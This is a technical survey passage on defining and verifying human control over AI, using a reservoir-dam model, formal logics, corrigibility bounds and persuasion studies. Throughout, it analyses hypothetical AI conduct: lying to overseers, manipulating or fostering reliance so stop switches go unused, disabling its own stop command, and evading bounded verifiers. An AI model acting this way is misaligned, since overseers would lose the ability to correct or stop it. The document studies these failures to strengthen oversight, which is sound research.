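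Memory does not help with the original question about the reservoir. After a week of high commands and high water, Responsive and Commands ignored have produced the same record, so any variable computed from the record has the same value in both. The verifier instead needs a second copy of the model, so that it can run two reservoirs side by side, with the same dam conditions but different commands, and look for a day when the outcomes differ. "The outcomes differ" is a state predicate of the pair. The original model has 39 states, so there are at most 39² = 1,521 pairs to check.

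Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k finite traces are always enough to expose a violation of a hyperproperty, checking the hyperproperty on a system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of that system. Noninterference in the reservoir qualifies with k = 2, provided that both copies have the same dam conditions and the AI makes no choices of its own. Generalized noninterference does not qualify for any k, because however many traces one has seen, another might supply the missing combination of commands and outcomes.

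### Permanent loss

Several definitions of loss of control require that people be unable to regain it. This kind of permanence differs from the one in the definition of safety. If the requirement is "people never lose control", losing control for one afternoon violates it permanently, even if people regain control by evening.

Let C label the states where people have control. On a particular trace, loss of control is permanent if, after some point, C is never true again. Forbidding this means requiring that C always eventually become true again, which is a liveness property, so no finite record could show a violation. It is more practical to label the states from which people *can* make C true again and forbid the AI to leave them, which is a safety property.

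Whether people can regain lost control through their own efforts depends on C. Suppose C is ⟨⟨Human⟩⟩F off, the ability to stop the AI at some time. If people had a strategy for regaining this ability, they could follow it and then stop the AI, so they would never have lost it. Once they do lose it, only the AI or chance could return it. Losses that people can reverse themselves appear only if C has a deadline. For example, if the stop command breaks and engineers need a week to repair it, people cannot stop the AI today, but they can still stop it eventually.

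Both versions describe what people could do, however much they would have to give up to do it. To capture the phrase "extremely costly" in the Safety Report's definition, they would need a further condition, such as a limit on what people may have to give up while they regain control.

### Slow erosion and the control meter

A check on each year's change can miss the steady loss of 5% a year in the earlier example. Adding one variable to the state to store people's initial influence solves this. The condition "at least 80% of the original amount" is then a state predicate, and it fails in the fifth year, when 77% is left.

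A moving window works less well. Suppose the rule allows human influence to fall by at most 10% in any ten years. An AI that erodes influence by 1% a year reduces it by 9.6% in a decade, so it never breaks the rule, although only 37% of the influence is left after a century. A fixed baseline would catch this, but it would also forbid reductions that people might reasonably choose, such as those from letting machines run the railways.

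All these calculations assume a number for influence. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* introduces one, a "control meter" L that starts at 0, when people have full control, and reaches 1 when they have none. After each action a, it changes by

Lₜ₊₁ = min{1, Lₜ + η(aₜ) + ξₜ},

where ξ is random noise that averages zero. The drift η(a), between 0 and 1, is the designer's estimate of how much action a erodes control. The designer sets it by hand, so the meter adds up prior judgements about actions. If the designer gives "report that the dam is sound" a drift of 0 without considering that the report might be false, the AI can mislead the overseer every day and the meter won't register it.

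Nayebi's definition of corrigibility forbids any move that raises the expected value of the meter above what doing nothing would give. Since doing nothing has zero drift and no action has negative drift, this effectively permits only actions to which the designer has assigned a drift of 0. The paper then bounds the probability that the meter ever exceeds a level λ within T rounds, if the AI commits none of the violations that the theorem covers:

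P(max Lₜ > λ) ≤ exp(−λ²/2T)

For λ = 1 and T = 100, the bound is about 0.995. It guarantees nothing, because the meter cannot exceed 1. For λ = 0.5, the bound is weaker, at 0.999. For any λ up to 1, the bound is at least about 0.61, even for a single round.

The bound is so weak because the proof allows the meter to move by as much as 1 in a round. If the noise never exceeded 0.01, the same method would give a bound of about 4 in a million for λ = 0.5 and T = 100. But after a million rounds the bound would be back at 0.999, because small random changes add up.

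The formula also allows L to fall below 0, although the paper places it between 0 and 1. Noise that averages zero must sometimes push a meter that starts at 0 below it. Adding a floor at 0 would invalidate the proof, because the noise could then raise a meter at 0 but not lower it. With noise of +0.1 or −0.1, equally likely, a meter with a floor would take 110 rounds on average to rise from 0 to 1, even if the AI chose only actions with no drift.

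### Limits on single steps

A limit on how much control each step may remove cannot by itself prevent a large loss. If every step may remove 0.001, a thousand steps can remove everything. A limit of zero is safe only if the estimates are exact. If the designer rounds drifts below 0.001 to zero, a thousand actions that each remove 0.0009 can remove 0.9 in total while the recorded drift stays at 0. A fixed limit on the running total is better and needs only one memory variable, but it also depends on accurate estimates and assumes that the effects of separate actions add up.

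The effect of removing a safeguard often depends on how many remain. Suppose people have ten independent switches, each of which can stop an AI. Removing one matters little while nine remain, but removing the last leaves people with no switch to stop the AI. A check on each step can work in this case if it examines the state the step leads to rather than the size of the change. If every permitted step from a state with at least five working switches leads to another such state, then people who start with at least five will still have at least five after any number of permitted steps. This is the usual way to prove a safety property, and the discriminating kernel also relies on it. The threshold should be well above one because switches can also fail by accident.

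Gradual disempowerment would make such a rule harder to apply, because many firms and AI systems would each contribute a little. Suppose a thousand firms each want to remove a different safeguard, and people can safely lose only 200. A limit of one safeguard per firm would allow all thousand removals. A total limit of 200 would stop the 201st firm, even though it had asked for no more than the others. The total limit would work only if someone kept count and had the power to refuse.

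## Influence on the human's own choices

Most of the definitions so far say, roughly, that people have control when outcomes follow their commands. An AI that influences those commands can satisfy these definitions and still get the outcomes it would have chosen itself. For example, even ten working off switches don't protect people if the AI can persuade them never to press one.

### Four ways to shape a command

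The reservoir can illustrate four ways of doing this. In each, every command works:

- *False information.* The AI reports "sound" every day, as in Overseer misled.
- *Withheld information.* The AI reports nothing, and the human, who hears no warning, never commands a stop.
- *Changed preferences.* The reports are true, but the AI persuades people to care more about uninterrupted service and less about floods. A day of running with an unsound dam is now worth 0.5 to them instead of −10, so they let the AI run.
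- *Dependence or threats.* The city has no water when the AI stops, as in Shutdown costly. A threat to cut off the water has the same effect if the AI would carry it out. If the AI is bluffing, the threat is false information.

The table shows which definitions give a worse verdict than they give for Responsive.

| Definition | False information | Withheld information | Changed preferences | Dependence |
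| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empowerment over one day | No | No | No | No |
| Effective empowerment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual power, with the four goals | Slightly | Slightly | No | Only if a goal includes the water supply |
| Every stop command leads to a halt | No | No | No | No |
| Vigilance and caution | If the danger is common enough | If the danger is common enough | Only by people's old values | Yes |
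| Ability to halt the AI on exactly the unsound days, given what the human sees | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the goal includes the water supply |

Changes to a person's preferences are the hardest kind of influence to detect. They lower effective empowerment, but a perfectly safe dam would lower it by the same amount, so a fall does not show that preferences have changed. Carey and Everitt say their conditions allow an AI to manipulate people, including by influencing their moods and preferences or even by making them vigilant, if it does enough good to compensate.

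### How well AI persuades people

The loophole matters more because AI can be good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

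| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with a chat about something else | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

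The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the improvement in their results was not statistically significant. Making the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater made much more difference, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner was making things up.

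In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. However, an overseer might talk to an AI every day. The participants were also paid volunteers judging public policy, so the results are only indirect evidence of how easily an AI could talk an engineer out of issuing a stop command.

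There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026), an analysis of real conversations, as finding measurable deference to AI.

### Removing the incentive

One repair is to give the AI no reason to influence people's choices. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A *path-specific objective* scores an action a by

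U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the value that the delicate part Z would have taken if the AI had chosen a default action ā. The AI gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing Z.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and a short cut earns 10, but a person is blocking the short cut. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. If the person's position is delicate and the objective assumes that they stay on the path, the agent treats the short cut as earning nothing, because the person would still be blocking it, and goes the long way round. If the person has fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short cut.

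Suppose the reservoir AI earns 1 for each day it runs, and we treat the human's command as delicate. With a path-specific objective that assumes the command an honest report would produce, the AI earns 0.9 a day whether it lies or not. As with utility indifference, it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. If it also had a tiny reward for keeping reports short, it would write "sound" every day because "unsound" has two more letters. The human would then never stop the AI, and the objective would not penalize this.

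Farquhar and colleagues say that such side effects can remain. Their method, path-specific objectives, is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and they consider stability hard to prove. They tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

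### Baselines, truthfulness and intent

A stricter fix would limit the influence itself by comparing what people choose with what they would have chosen without the AI. This comparison needs a baseline, and there are two plausible ones in the reservoir example. A human who receives no report might never stop the AI, or might stop it every day to be safe.

| Baseline without a report | Days on which the honest AI changes the command | Days on which the lying AI changes the command |
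| --- | --- | --- |
| Never stop | 10% | 0% |
| Stop every day | 90% | 100% |

With the first baseline, any limit that allows the honest AI also allows the liar, and a 5% limit would forbid only the honest one. With the second, a limit must permit changes on at least 90% of days to allow any useful advice. These problems arise because good advice changes what people do, often more than bad advice does. The baseline also gets harder to defend over time, because people who have relied on an AI for years may no longer be able to do what they once could alone.

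Requiring the AI to tell the truth would exclude the lying AI, but truthful statements can mislead. Suppose the dam has ten gauges and on unsound days only one of them gives an abnormal reading. An AI that reports only the other nine says nothing false. One could require it to report all ten, but a real system might have thousands of gauges, and people who receive thousands of readings may miss the one that matters. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly worry that AI persuasion may give people more claims than they can sort through. People need a report that leads them to the decision they would make if they knew everything the AI knows and had time to think about it. Checking whether a report does this requires knowing what they value.

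Formal definitions of deception and manipulation usually include a condition about the AI's intentions or incentives. Ward and colleagues (2023) define deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) call an AI manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, intentionally and covertly. These definitions sensibly exclude honest mistakes, such as an AI reporting "sound" because of a broken sensor.

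Definitions based on intent cannot define human control, because a false report makes it just as hard for the human to stop the AI when it should be stopped, whether the report comes from a liar or a broken sensor. Farquhar and colleagues count an influence as intentional only if the AI has an incentive over the thing it influences, so their recommendation system could shift its users' tastes unintentionally. Definitions based on intent might suit rules about how AI should behave, but a specification for human control has to cover unintended effects too.

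### Which version of the person should judge

When an AI changes what people want, they may be glad of the change afterward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's outlook by a variable θ that the AI's actions can change. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times.

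In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes this at first and scores it −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each further exposure 100. The AI might maximise either of two totals:

- *Real-time reward*, Σ R_θₜ, in which Bob judges each step by the outlook he has at the time. If there are more than two steps, the best policy is always to show him conspiracy theories, because the later scores outweigh the first.
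- *Initial reward*, Σ R_θ₀, in which Bob's original outlook judges every step. The AI then leaves him alone. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one.

Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time are close to the first kind, since users click according to their current tastes. The second kind can preserve a person's faults. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the values of a user, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them without it.

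The choice also matters in the reservoir example. A city that the AI has persuaded to mind floods less gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 a day by its new values, but −0.1 by its old ones. An unpersuaded city that stops the AI on unsound days gets 0.9. An AI that maximises real-time satisfaction therefore has a reason to persuade the city, and it can do so without lying.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that each objective either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that the AI can do nothing in many settings. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that many people would approve of. For example, instead of showing Bob conspiracy theories, the AI might get him to take up running, which he hates at first but later would not give up.

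### A model of advice

Oberman leaves preferences fixed and studies dependence on an AI that can only give advice. The AI's messages can help change how often people ignore it, so their freedom to ignore it may not be enough to make it safe.

In the model, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each message m, this reliance becomes

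εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ).

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η(m) is how much the message builds it. Flattering messages, for example, have a high η.

Let V(x) be the value of what the person could achieve alone from state x of the world, judged by their original utility function. Let W(x, ε) be the value they can guarantee whatever the AI says, on the assumption that reliance stays at ε. The *disempowerment index* is V(x₀), what they could have achieved alone at the start, minus what they can now expect given the AI's actual advice. On average over possible histories, it equals

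[V(x₀) − V(xₜ)] + [V(xₜ) − W(xₜ, εₜ)] − credit.

The first bracket is the *displacement term*, the loss from changes the AI has already made to the world. The second is the *channel term*, the part of the guarantee that people lose by relying on the AI. The credit is how much better the AI's actual advice is than the worst it could give.

To adapt this to the reservoir, suppose the human follows every report. Without a report, the human can do no better than stop the AI every day, so V is 0. In the worst case, the AI reports "sound" on unsound days and "unsound" on sound ones, for a loss of 1 a day.

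| Situation | Displacement term | Channel term | Credit | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| Overseer misled | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The index distinguishes the honest AI from the liar by measuring how well people are doing, so a kind AI that nobody could resist would get a good score. The channel term is closer to measuring control because it measures how far people depend on the AI's goodwill, and they depend on it completely whether the AI is honest or lying.

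Oberman's main results assume that the AI can recommend anything the person could do, which the paper calls the *echo* condition. Under this condition, relying more on the AI never increases what the person can guarantee. The model simplifies by assuming that people either follow advice or ignore it, which excludes someone who is told to turn left, infers that there is traffic ahead, and picks a third route. It also uses a single number for reliance on every topic and assumes that people's unaided abilities never decline.

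### What limits on influence achieve

An AI that maximizes approval over time may have a reason to make a person rely on its advice. Suppose each message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises ε, the share of advice the person follows, by 1% of the gap between ε and 1. Suppose also that full reliance would raise approval by 1 in every later round. If reliance doesn't fade, building it is worthwhile only if the AI's discount factor γ is above about 0.91. With γ = 0.95 and ε starting at 0, the best plan is to send 64 such messages in a row, until the person follows about 47% of the advice, and then stop.

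Oberman compares three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Limits the channel term | Removes the incentive to build reliance | Limits displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check the level of influence once, at launch | No | No | No |
| Cap ε permanently from outside | Yes | Not if the cap leaves room to build | No |
| Reset ε regularly by wiping the AI's memory | Not in general | Yes, if sessions are short enough | No |

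The launch check requires that no message change behaviour by more than the current ε. Every message passes, because people follow advice only with probability ε. The check does not prevent ε from rising.

A cap at ε̄ limits the channel term to ε̄/(1 − γ)². If each round is worth at most 1 and γ is 0.95, all future rounds together are worth at most 20. A cap of 1% then limits the loss to 4, but a cap of 5% has no effect because it limits the loss to 20, the maximum value of all future rounds.

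A cap also does not prevent lasting damage. Suppose the world can fall into a bad state from which it never recovers, and the AI always recommends the step that leads there. With a 1% cap, the world has only about a 5% chance of avoiding that state for 300 rounds. The cap does limit the total loss, counted from the first day with later losses discounted, for a person who otherwise keeps to their own best plan. The displacement term has no such limit because it measures the damage anew at each date.

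A reset works by leaving the AI too little time to benefit from reliance. In a 15-round session, the AI loses 0.1 by sending a message that builds reliance and gains back at most 0.097. In a 16-round session it can gain back 0.102, so it starts to build reliance.

Both safeguards also reduce the AI's usefulness. If the reservoir's human followed the report on only 10% of days and stopped the AI on the rest, the worst possible loss would fall from 1 a day to 0.1, but the benefit of an honest AI would also fall, from 0.9 to 0.09. Someone also has to enforce the cap, and Oberman notes that the institutions that might do so are made up of people who use AI themselves.

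### Authority in form but not in force

*The Veto Variable* considers an AI whose goal really is human welfare. Killing people would defeat that goal, but the AI may serve it better if its overseers interrupt it less often, because they might interrupt it for reasons unrelated to welfare, such as legal liability or commercial pressure. The paper separates people's *capacity* to override an AI from their *propensity* to do so. An AI could reduce the propensity almost to zero without harming anyone or tampering with the override switch, leaving people with authority in name only.

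The paper argues that giving an AI a goal that includes people's autonomy doesn't rule out its manipulating the people who can override it, because a few people usually hold the override on behalf of many. If 1,000 people oversee an AI that serves 8 billion, and everyone's welfare counts equally, those 1,000 account for one part in 8 million of the total. Even if manipulation destroyed all of their welfare, the total would still rise if fewer interruptions added more than that amount.

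This argument assumes that the goal adds up welfare across people, that manipulating the overseers harms only the overseers, and that the AI sees no benefit in being corrected. If everyone loses something when their overseers are no longer independent, the total harm grows with the population. If the AI does see a benefit in being corrected, it has its own reason to keep its overseers well informed. According to the paper, manipulation may also not be worthwhile, in which case the argument has no practical consequence. The argument therefore identifies a possible incentive but doesn't show that any existing AI has it.

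The paper also distinguishes manipulation, which it calls *capture*, from earned trust, since both make people less likely to intervene. The usual causal test looks for a path from the AI's decision through the human's observations to the AI's utility. This doesn't separate the two, because an AI that does good work and lets people see it also influences them along such a path. The paper therefore considers how well the AI could do if someone kept the human's observations truthful. Its influence is trust if it could do just as well, and capture if it would do worse, because it was then benefiting from distorted observations. In the reservoir example, an AI that gets a utility of 1 for each day it runs fails this test, because truthful reports reduce its utility from 1 to 0.9, while an AI that shares the city's utility passes.

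The test works only when people can understand what they observe. If an AI's behavior becomes too complicated for its overseers to evaluate, they cannot make an informed decision to leave it alone. The paper concludes that any decrease in their willingness to intervene would then count as capture, even if the AI were perfectly honest.

### Whether legitimate influence needs a theory of autonomy

A definition of legitimate influence through information might not need a theory of autonomy. Keeping what people observe truthful requires a model of what they see and which facts matter to their decision, but not a view about what makes a choice their own. Oberman's guarantee doesn't need such a view either. It follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which being subject to another's arbitrary power is a loss even if that power is never used. But the guarantee treats reliance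 on an honest adviser the same as reliance on a liar, so it can't tell which adviser is legitimate.

For preferences, a theory of autonomy is probably unavoidable. Bob coming to believe conspiracy theories and Bob coming to enjoy running can have the same mathematical description, so no purely mathematical rule can forbid one and allow the other. Requiring Bob's approval both before and after the change would forbid the conspiracy theories, but also the running, which he hates at first. If people could authorise changes in advance, Bob could ask for help to take up running. But Charlie endorses his unhealthy thoughts and would never ask for help with them. To let the AI help Charlie without letting it change Bob's preferences freely, someone has to decide which changes of mind count as a person's own, and that decision is itself a theory of autonomy, even if a crude one.

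## What a verifier can check, and what the model must say about people

A definition of control is useful for guaranteed safe AI only if a verifier can finish checking it. The definitions covered so far differ enormously in how much computation this takes, and under one natural set of assumptions no algorithm can do it. The checks that need the least computation tend to leave out what people know. Accounting for this knowledge takes more computation and a model that contains more about people.

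### What each check costs

The table gives the worst-case time or memory needed to decide whether a formula is true of a finite model. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) collects the results for coalitions and strategies, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) collects those for comparisons between histories. "Polynomial" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. PSPACE means the memory needed grows no faster than such a power, though the known methods may take exponential time. An alternation is a switch between "for every" and "there is" in a formula.

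| What the verifier checks | What strategies may depend on | Worst-case cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation tree logic (CTL) | No strategies | Polynomial |
| Alternating-time logic (ATL) | The whole state, with or without memory | Polynomial |
| ATL | What each person sees now | Δ₂ᴾ-complete: a polynomial number of hard searches |
| ATL | Everything each person has seen so far | Undecidable |
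| Strategy logic | The whole history | Non-elementary: another exponential for each alternation |
| Strategy logic | What each person sees now | PSPACE-complete |
| Strategy logic | Everything each person has seen so far | Undecidable |
| HyperLTL, no alternation | No strategies | Polynomial |
| HyperLTL, one alternation | No strategies | PSPACE-complete |
| HyperLTL, *k* alternations | No strategies | Memory grows as a tower of *k* − 1 exponentials |

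Alur and colleagues showed that checking ATL takes time proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula, just as for CTL. Specifying *who* can stop the AI therefore adds almost no checking time, provided that those people can observe the system's full state.

Checking strategy logic takes a lot of computation mainly when the verifier has to search for strategies. If the AI's policy is known and needs only a limited memory, the verifier can add that memory to the states, delete every move the AI never makes and check an ATL formula on what remains. A designer who wants the verifier to find an acceptable policy may need the full logic. Mogavero and colleagues report that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the time needed to check it. Checking their fragment, which allows one goal at a time, takes doubly exponential time.

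Even a polynomial-time check can be infeasible, because the model itself may be too large. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) points out that the complexity of checking ATL with hidden information comes on top of the growth in states when several components run together. One reservoir has 39 states, so ten independent reservoirs have 39¹⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁵.

### Why hidden information and comparisons cost more

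If people can see the whole state, the verifier can work backwards and choose the best move in each state separately. This method fails when some information is hidden, because people must make the same move in all states that look alike to them. In Overseer misled, a verifier that treated sound and unsound mornings separately would find a good move for each and wrongly conclude that the human can always act correctly. According to *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023), the backward method cannot be adapted to hidden information.

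The verifier has to check whole strategies instead. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to guess a strategy that depends only on what people can see, delete the moves it never uses, and run the ordinary CTL check on the rest. Each check is fast, but there may be many strategies to try. The human at the reservoir has only nine strategies, but with 20 possible reports there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

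Memory makes this much worse. Over ten days, a human who hears one of two reports each morning may have to make a decision after any of 2,046 different sequences of reports. This gives about 10⁹⁷⁶ strategies, and if there is no last day, the strategies can't all be listed. For a group whose members see different things, the problem has no general solution. Dima and Tiplea's *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by building games that simulate computer programs. A verifier that could solve every such game could also determine which programs run forever, which no algorithm can do.

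*Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) gets around this result by restoring decidability for groups whose observations form a hierarchy, so that each member sees at least as much as the next. A single overseer always satisfies this condition. The board whose first two members each see a different gate does not, but it would if the first member could see both gates.

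Another way is to limit people to natural strategies, the short lists of rules introduced earlier. Malvone lists ATL with these strategies as PSPACE-complete, even with hidden information and memory. This restriction suits only the coalitions that must be able to stop the AI. For coalitions that must not be able to seize control alone, it could make the verifier miss a complicated plan that works.

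Comparing histories takes a lot of computation for a different reason. Noninterference in the reservoir needs only the two-copy check described earlier, but generalized noninterference requires every combination of histories to have a suitable partner. The verifier can't settle on one partner early because later events may rule it out. It therefore has to track the whole set of states that possible partners might have reached. With 39 states, there are up to 2³⁹ such sets, or about 550 billion. Another alternation between "every" and "some" can require sets of those sets.

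These are worst cases. *AutoHyper* (2023) tested randomly generated formulas with one to four alternations and found that running time increased much less than the theoretical bounds, though random formulas may be easier than those an engineer would write. A model without loops is also easier to check, and Finkbeiner reports that PSPACE is then enough for any number of alternations. Numbering the days of one year would remove the loops from the reservoir model but increase it from 39 states to about 14,000.

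### What no procedure can decide

All the decidable cases above assume a finite model. But an AI is a program, and no single memory limit covers every program people could write. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

No procedure can correctly determine, for every AI, whether it violates corrigibility. For any computer program P, one can build an AI that runs P in the background and disables its own stop command if P finishes. This AI violates corrigibility if and only if P finishes. A procedure that gave the right answer for every AI could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

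Nayebi concludes that overseers must restrict the class of agents, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to choose the first option. Guaranteed safe AI depends on that restriction, because it requires developers to supply a proof with their system.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all agents, but leaves open whether some method works for a particular one. For example, we can prove that a program that counts to ten finishes, even though no method can decide this for every program. Similarly, the labelling procedure always finishes on the reservoir model. A verifier can also return "don't know" and reject any system it can't prove safe. The theorem implies that such a verifier will reject some safe systems unless it sometimes accepts an unsafe one or fails to answer.

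(Any real computer has finite memory, so in principle its behaviour is decidable. But a gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so this is little practical help.)

Nayebi's second result concerns a fixed number of steps, H. The verifier simulates many runs of H steps, estimates how often a violation occurs, with random noise added for privacy, and accepts the agent if the estimate is below 1/4. This takes polynomial time. However, the paper defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of a violation within H steps, which this test doesn't establish. An AI that disabled its stop command in one run out of ten would normally pass, because the estimate would be close to 0.1. Ruling out a violation rate of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about 3 million runs without a violation. The test is therefore closer to the testing that guaranteed safe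 AI was meant to improve on than to a proof.

If each step has finitely many outcomes, the verifier can do an exact check by examining every run of H steps. With six combinations of report and command a day, 30 days give about 2 × 10²³ runs, though a model that merges equivalent situations, as the reservoir model does, needs far fewer calculations. Either way, the result covers only H steps, so an AI that waited until step H + 1 to disable its stop command would pass. Jamroga and colleagues note that such a bounded check can leave a requirement about all future time unresolved.

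### What each definition needs to know about people

Besides computing power, verification requires someone to represent people in the model. The table shows what the main definitions require.

| Definition | People's actions | What they observe | How they behave | What they value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obedience, or "every stop command leads to a halt" | The stop command | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
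| Empowerment | All that count | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Discriminating kernel | All, with their limits | Usually assumed to be everything | Not needed | A safe set |
| Coalition ability with hidden information | All, for each member | Needed for each member | Not needed | A result to secure |
| Effective empowerment | All that count | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Individual power | All | Needed | Needed for every goal | A list of goals |
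| Vigilance and caution | The stop command | Needed | Needed | A utility function |

None of the definitions in the first three rows detects the lie in Overseer misled. Those in the other four rows can, though some do so only if the danger is common enough or the list of goals includes the right one. Coalition ability with hidden information looks like the best trade-off here because it doesn't require a utility function or a prediction of what people will do, but it doesn't show that people will use the ability they have.

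Facts about actions and observations are also easier to establish than the rest. An engineer can test whether a button works and list what a screen displays, but predicting how an operator would behave with a goal they have never had requires a theory of that operator.

### Predicting people or allowing for all of them

A model of human behaviour can assign a probability to each response a person might make in each situation. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model "would constitute an AGI system". A proof that relied on it would depend on one advanced AI to show that another is safe.

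Errors in the prediction cause errors in the guarantee. If a model predicts that the human in Responsive heeds 99% of warnings, the predicted share of dangerous days is 0.1%. If the human heeds only 90%, the actual share is 1%.

The reservoir model already uses their alternative, nondeterminism, which requires the verifier to prove the specification for every behaviour in a set. A single system can combine nondeterminism with precise models of its machinery. Nondeterminism works very well for obedience. In Responsive, a stop command halts the AI whichever of the nine rules the human follows, so the verifier doesn't need a model of human psychology.

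A verifier that must cover all nine rules can't prove vigilance, even with an honest and obedient AI. With the earlier payoffs, a human in Responsive is vigilant only if they command a stop whenever the report is "unsound". Three of the nine rules do this, and one of the other six is never to command a stop. In Overseer misled, vigilance requires a stop whenever the report is "sound", which three of the nine rules also satisfy. The check therefore fails in both situations and doesn't distinguish the honest AI from the dishonest one.

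If a specification allows no dangerous days, whatever people do, Responsive fails it because the human might ignore a warning. The self-halting AI passes, although it obeys nobody. An AI that both obeys people and halts by itself would also pass, but the specification gives a designer no reason to prefer it. Requiring safety under every human behaviour favours AIs whose safety doesn't depend on people, so a separate requirement has to protect people's control.

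A compromise is to allow a limited set of human behaviours, such as ignoring at most 5% of warnings. In Responsive, at most 0.5% of days are then dangerous. If lapses are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous day in a year can still be as high as 84%. The 5% limit is also an assumption about people that the AI may be able to make false. If it persuades the human to ignore more warnings than the limit allows, the proof no longer applies.

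Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a world model overestimate the possible effects of the AI and its environment where feasible. This is cautious when the specification forbids something, because extra possibilities only make the proof harder. But they can make a claim about what people are able to do easier to prove. If the model gives people an action they don't have, such as cutting a power cable that is out of reach, the verifier may prove that they can stop the AI when they can't. Empowerment would also be too high. For definitions of control, a cautious model should therefore overestimate what the AI can do and underestimate what people can do.

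### How long a guarantee lasts

The model will sometimes be wrong, however it represents people. If the chance of a model error, ε, is at most 0.001 a day, the bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ given at the start implies that a guarantee over 1,000 days holds with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Raising this to 0.99 would require an ε of about one in 100,000 a day.

The bound is pessimistic because many errors in a model do no harm. But it may also be too generous, because it treats ε as the chance of an error on a day with no earlier errors. If 0.001 is instead each day's overall chance of an error, and no two errors occur in the same run, every run of 1,000 days could contain exactly one error, and the guaranteed probability would be 0. The value of ε may also depend on the AI, since a system that gains from situations the model gets wrong may steer towards them.

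Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that the most worrying AIs are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such AIs are possible, sufficiently accurate world models are too. This is a reasonable argument that accurate models can exist, but it gives less reason to expect a model that people could audit, especially a model of their own behaviour.

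For any fixed ε above 0, the bound approaches 0 as n grows. Under this bound, a proof that people *always* keep control in the model therefore gives no assurance about the indefinite future of the real world. Regular audits could help by correcting the model and restarting the count, as long as the auditors can still stop the AI when they find an error.
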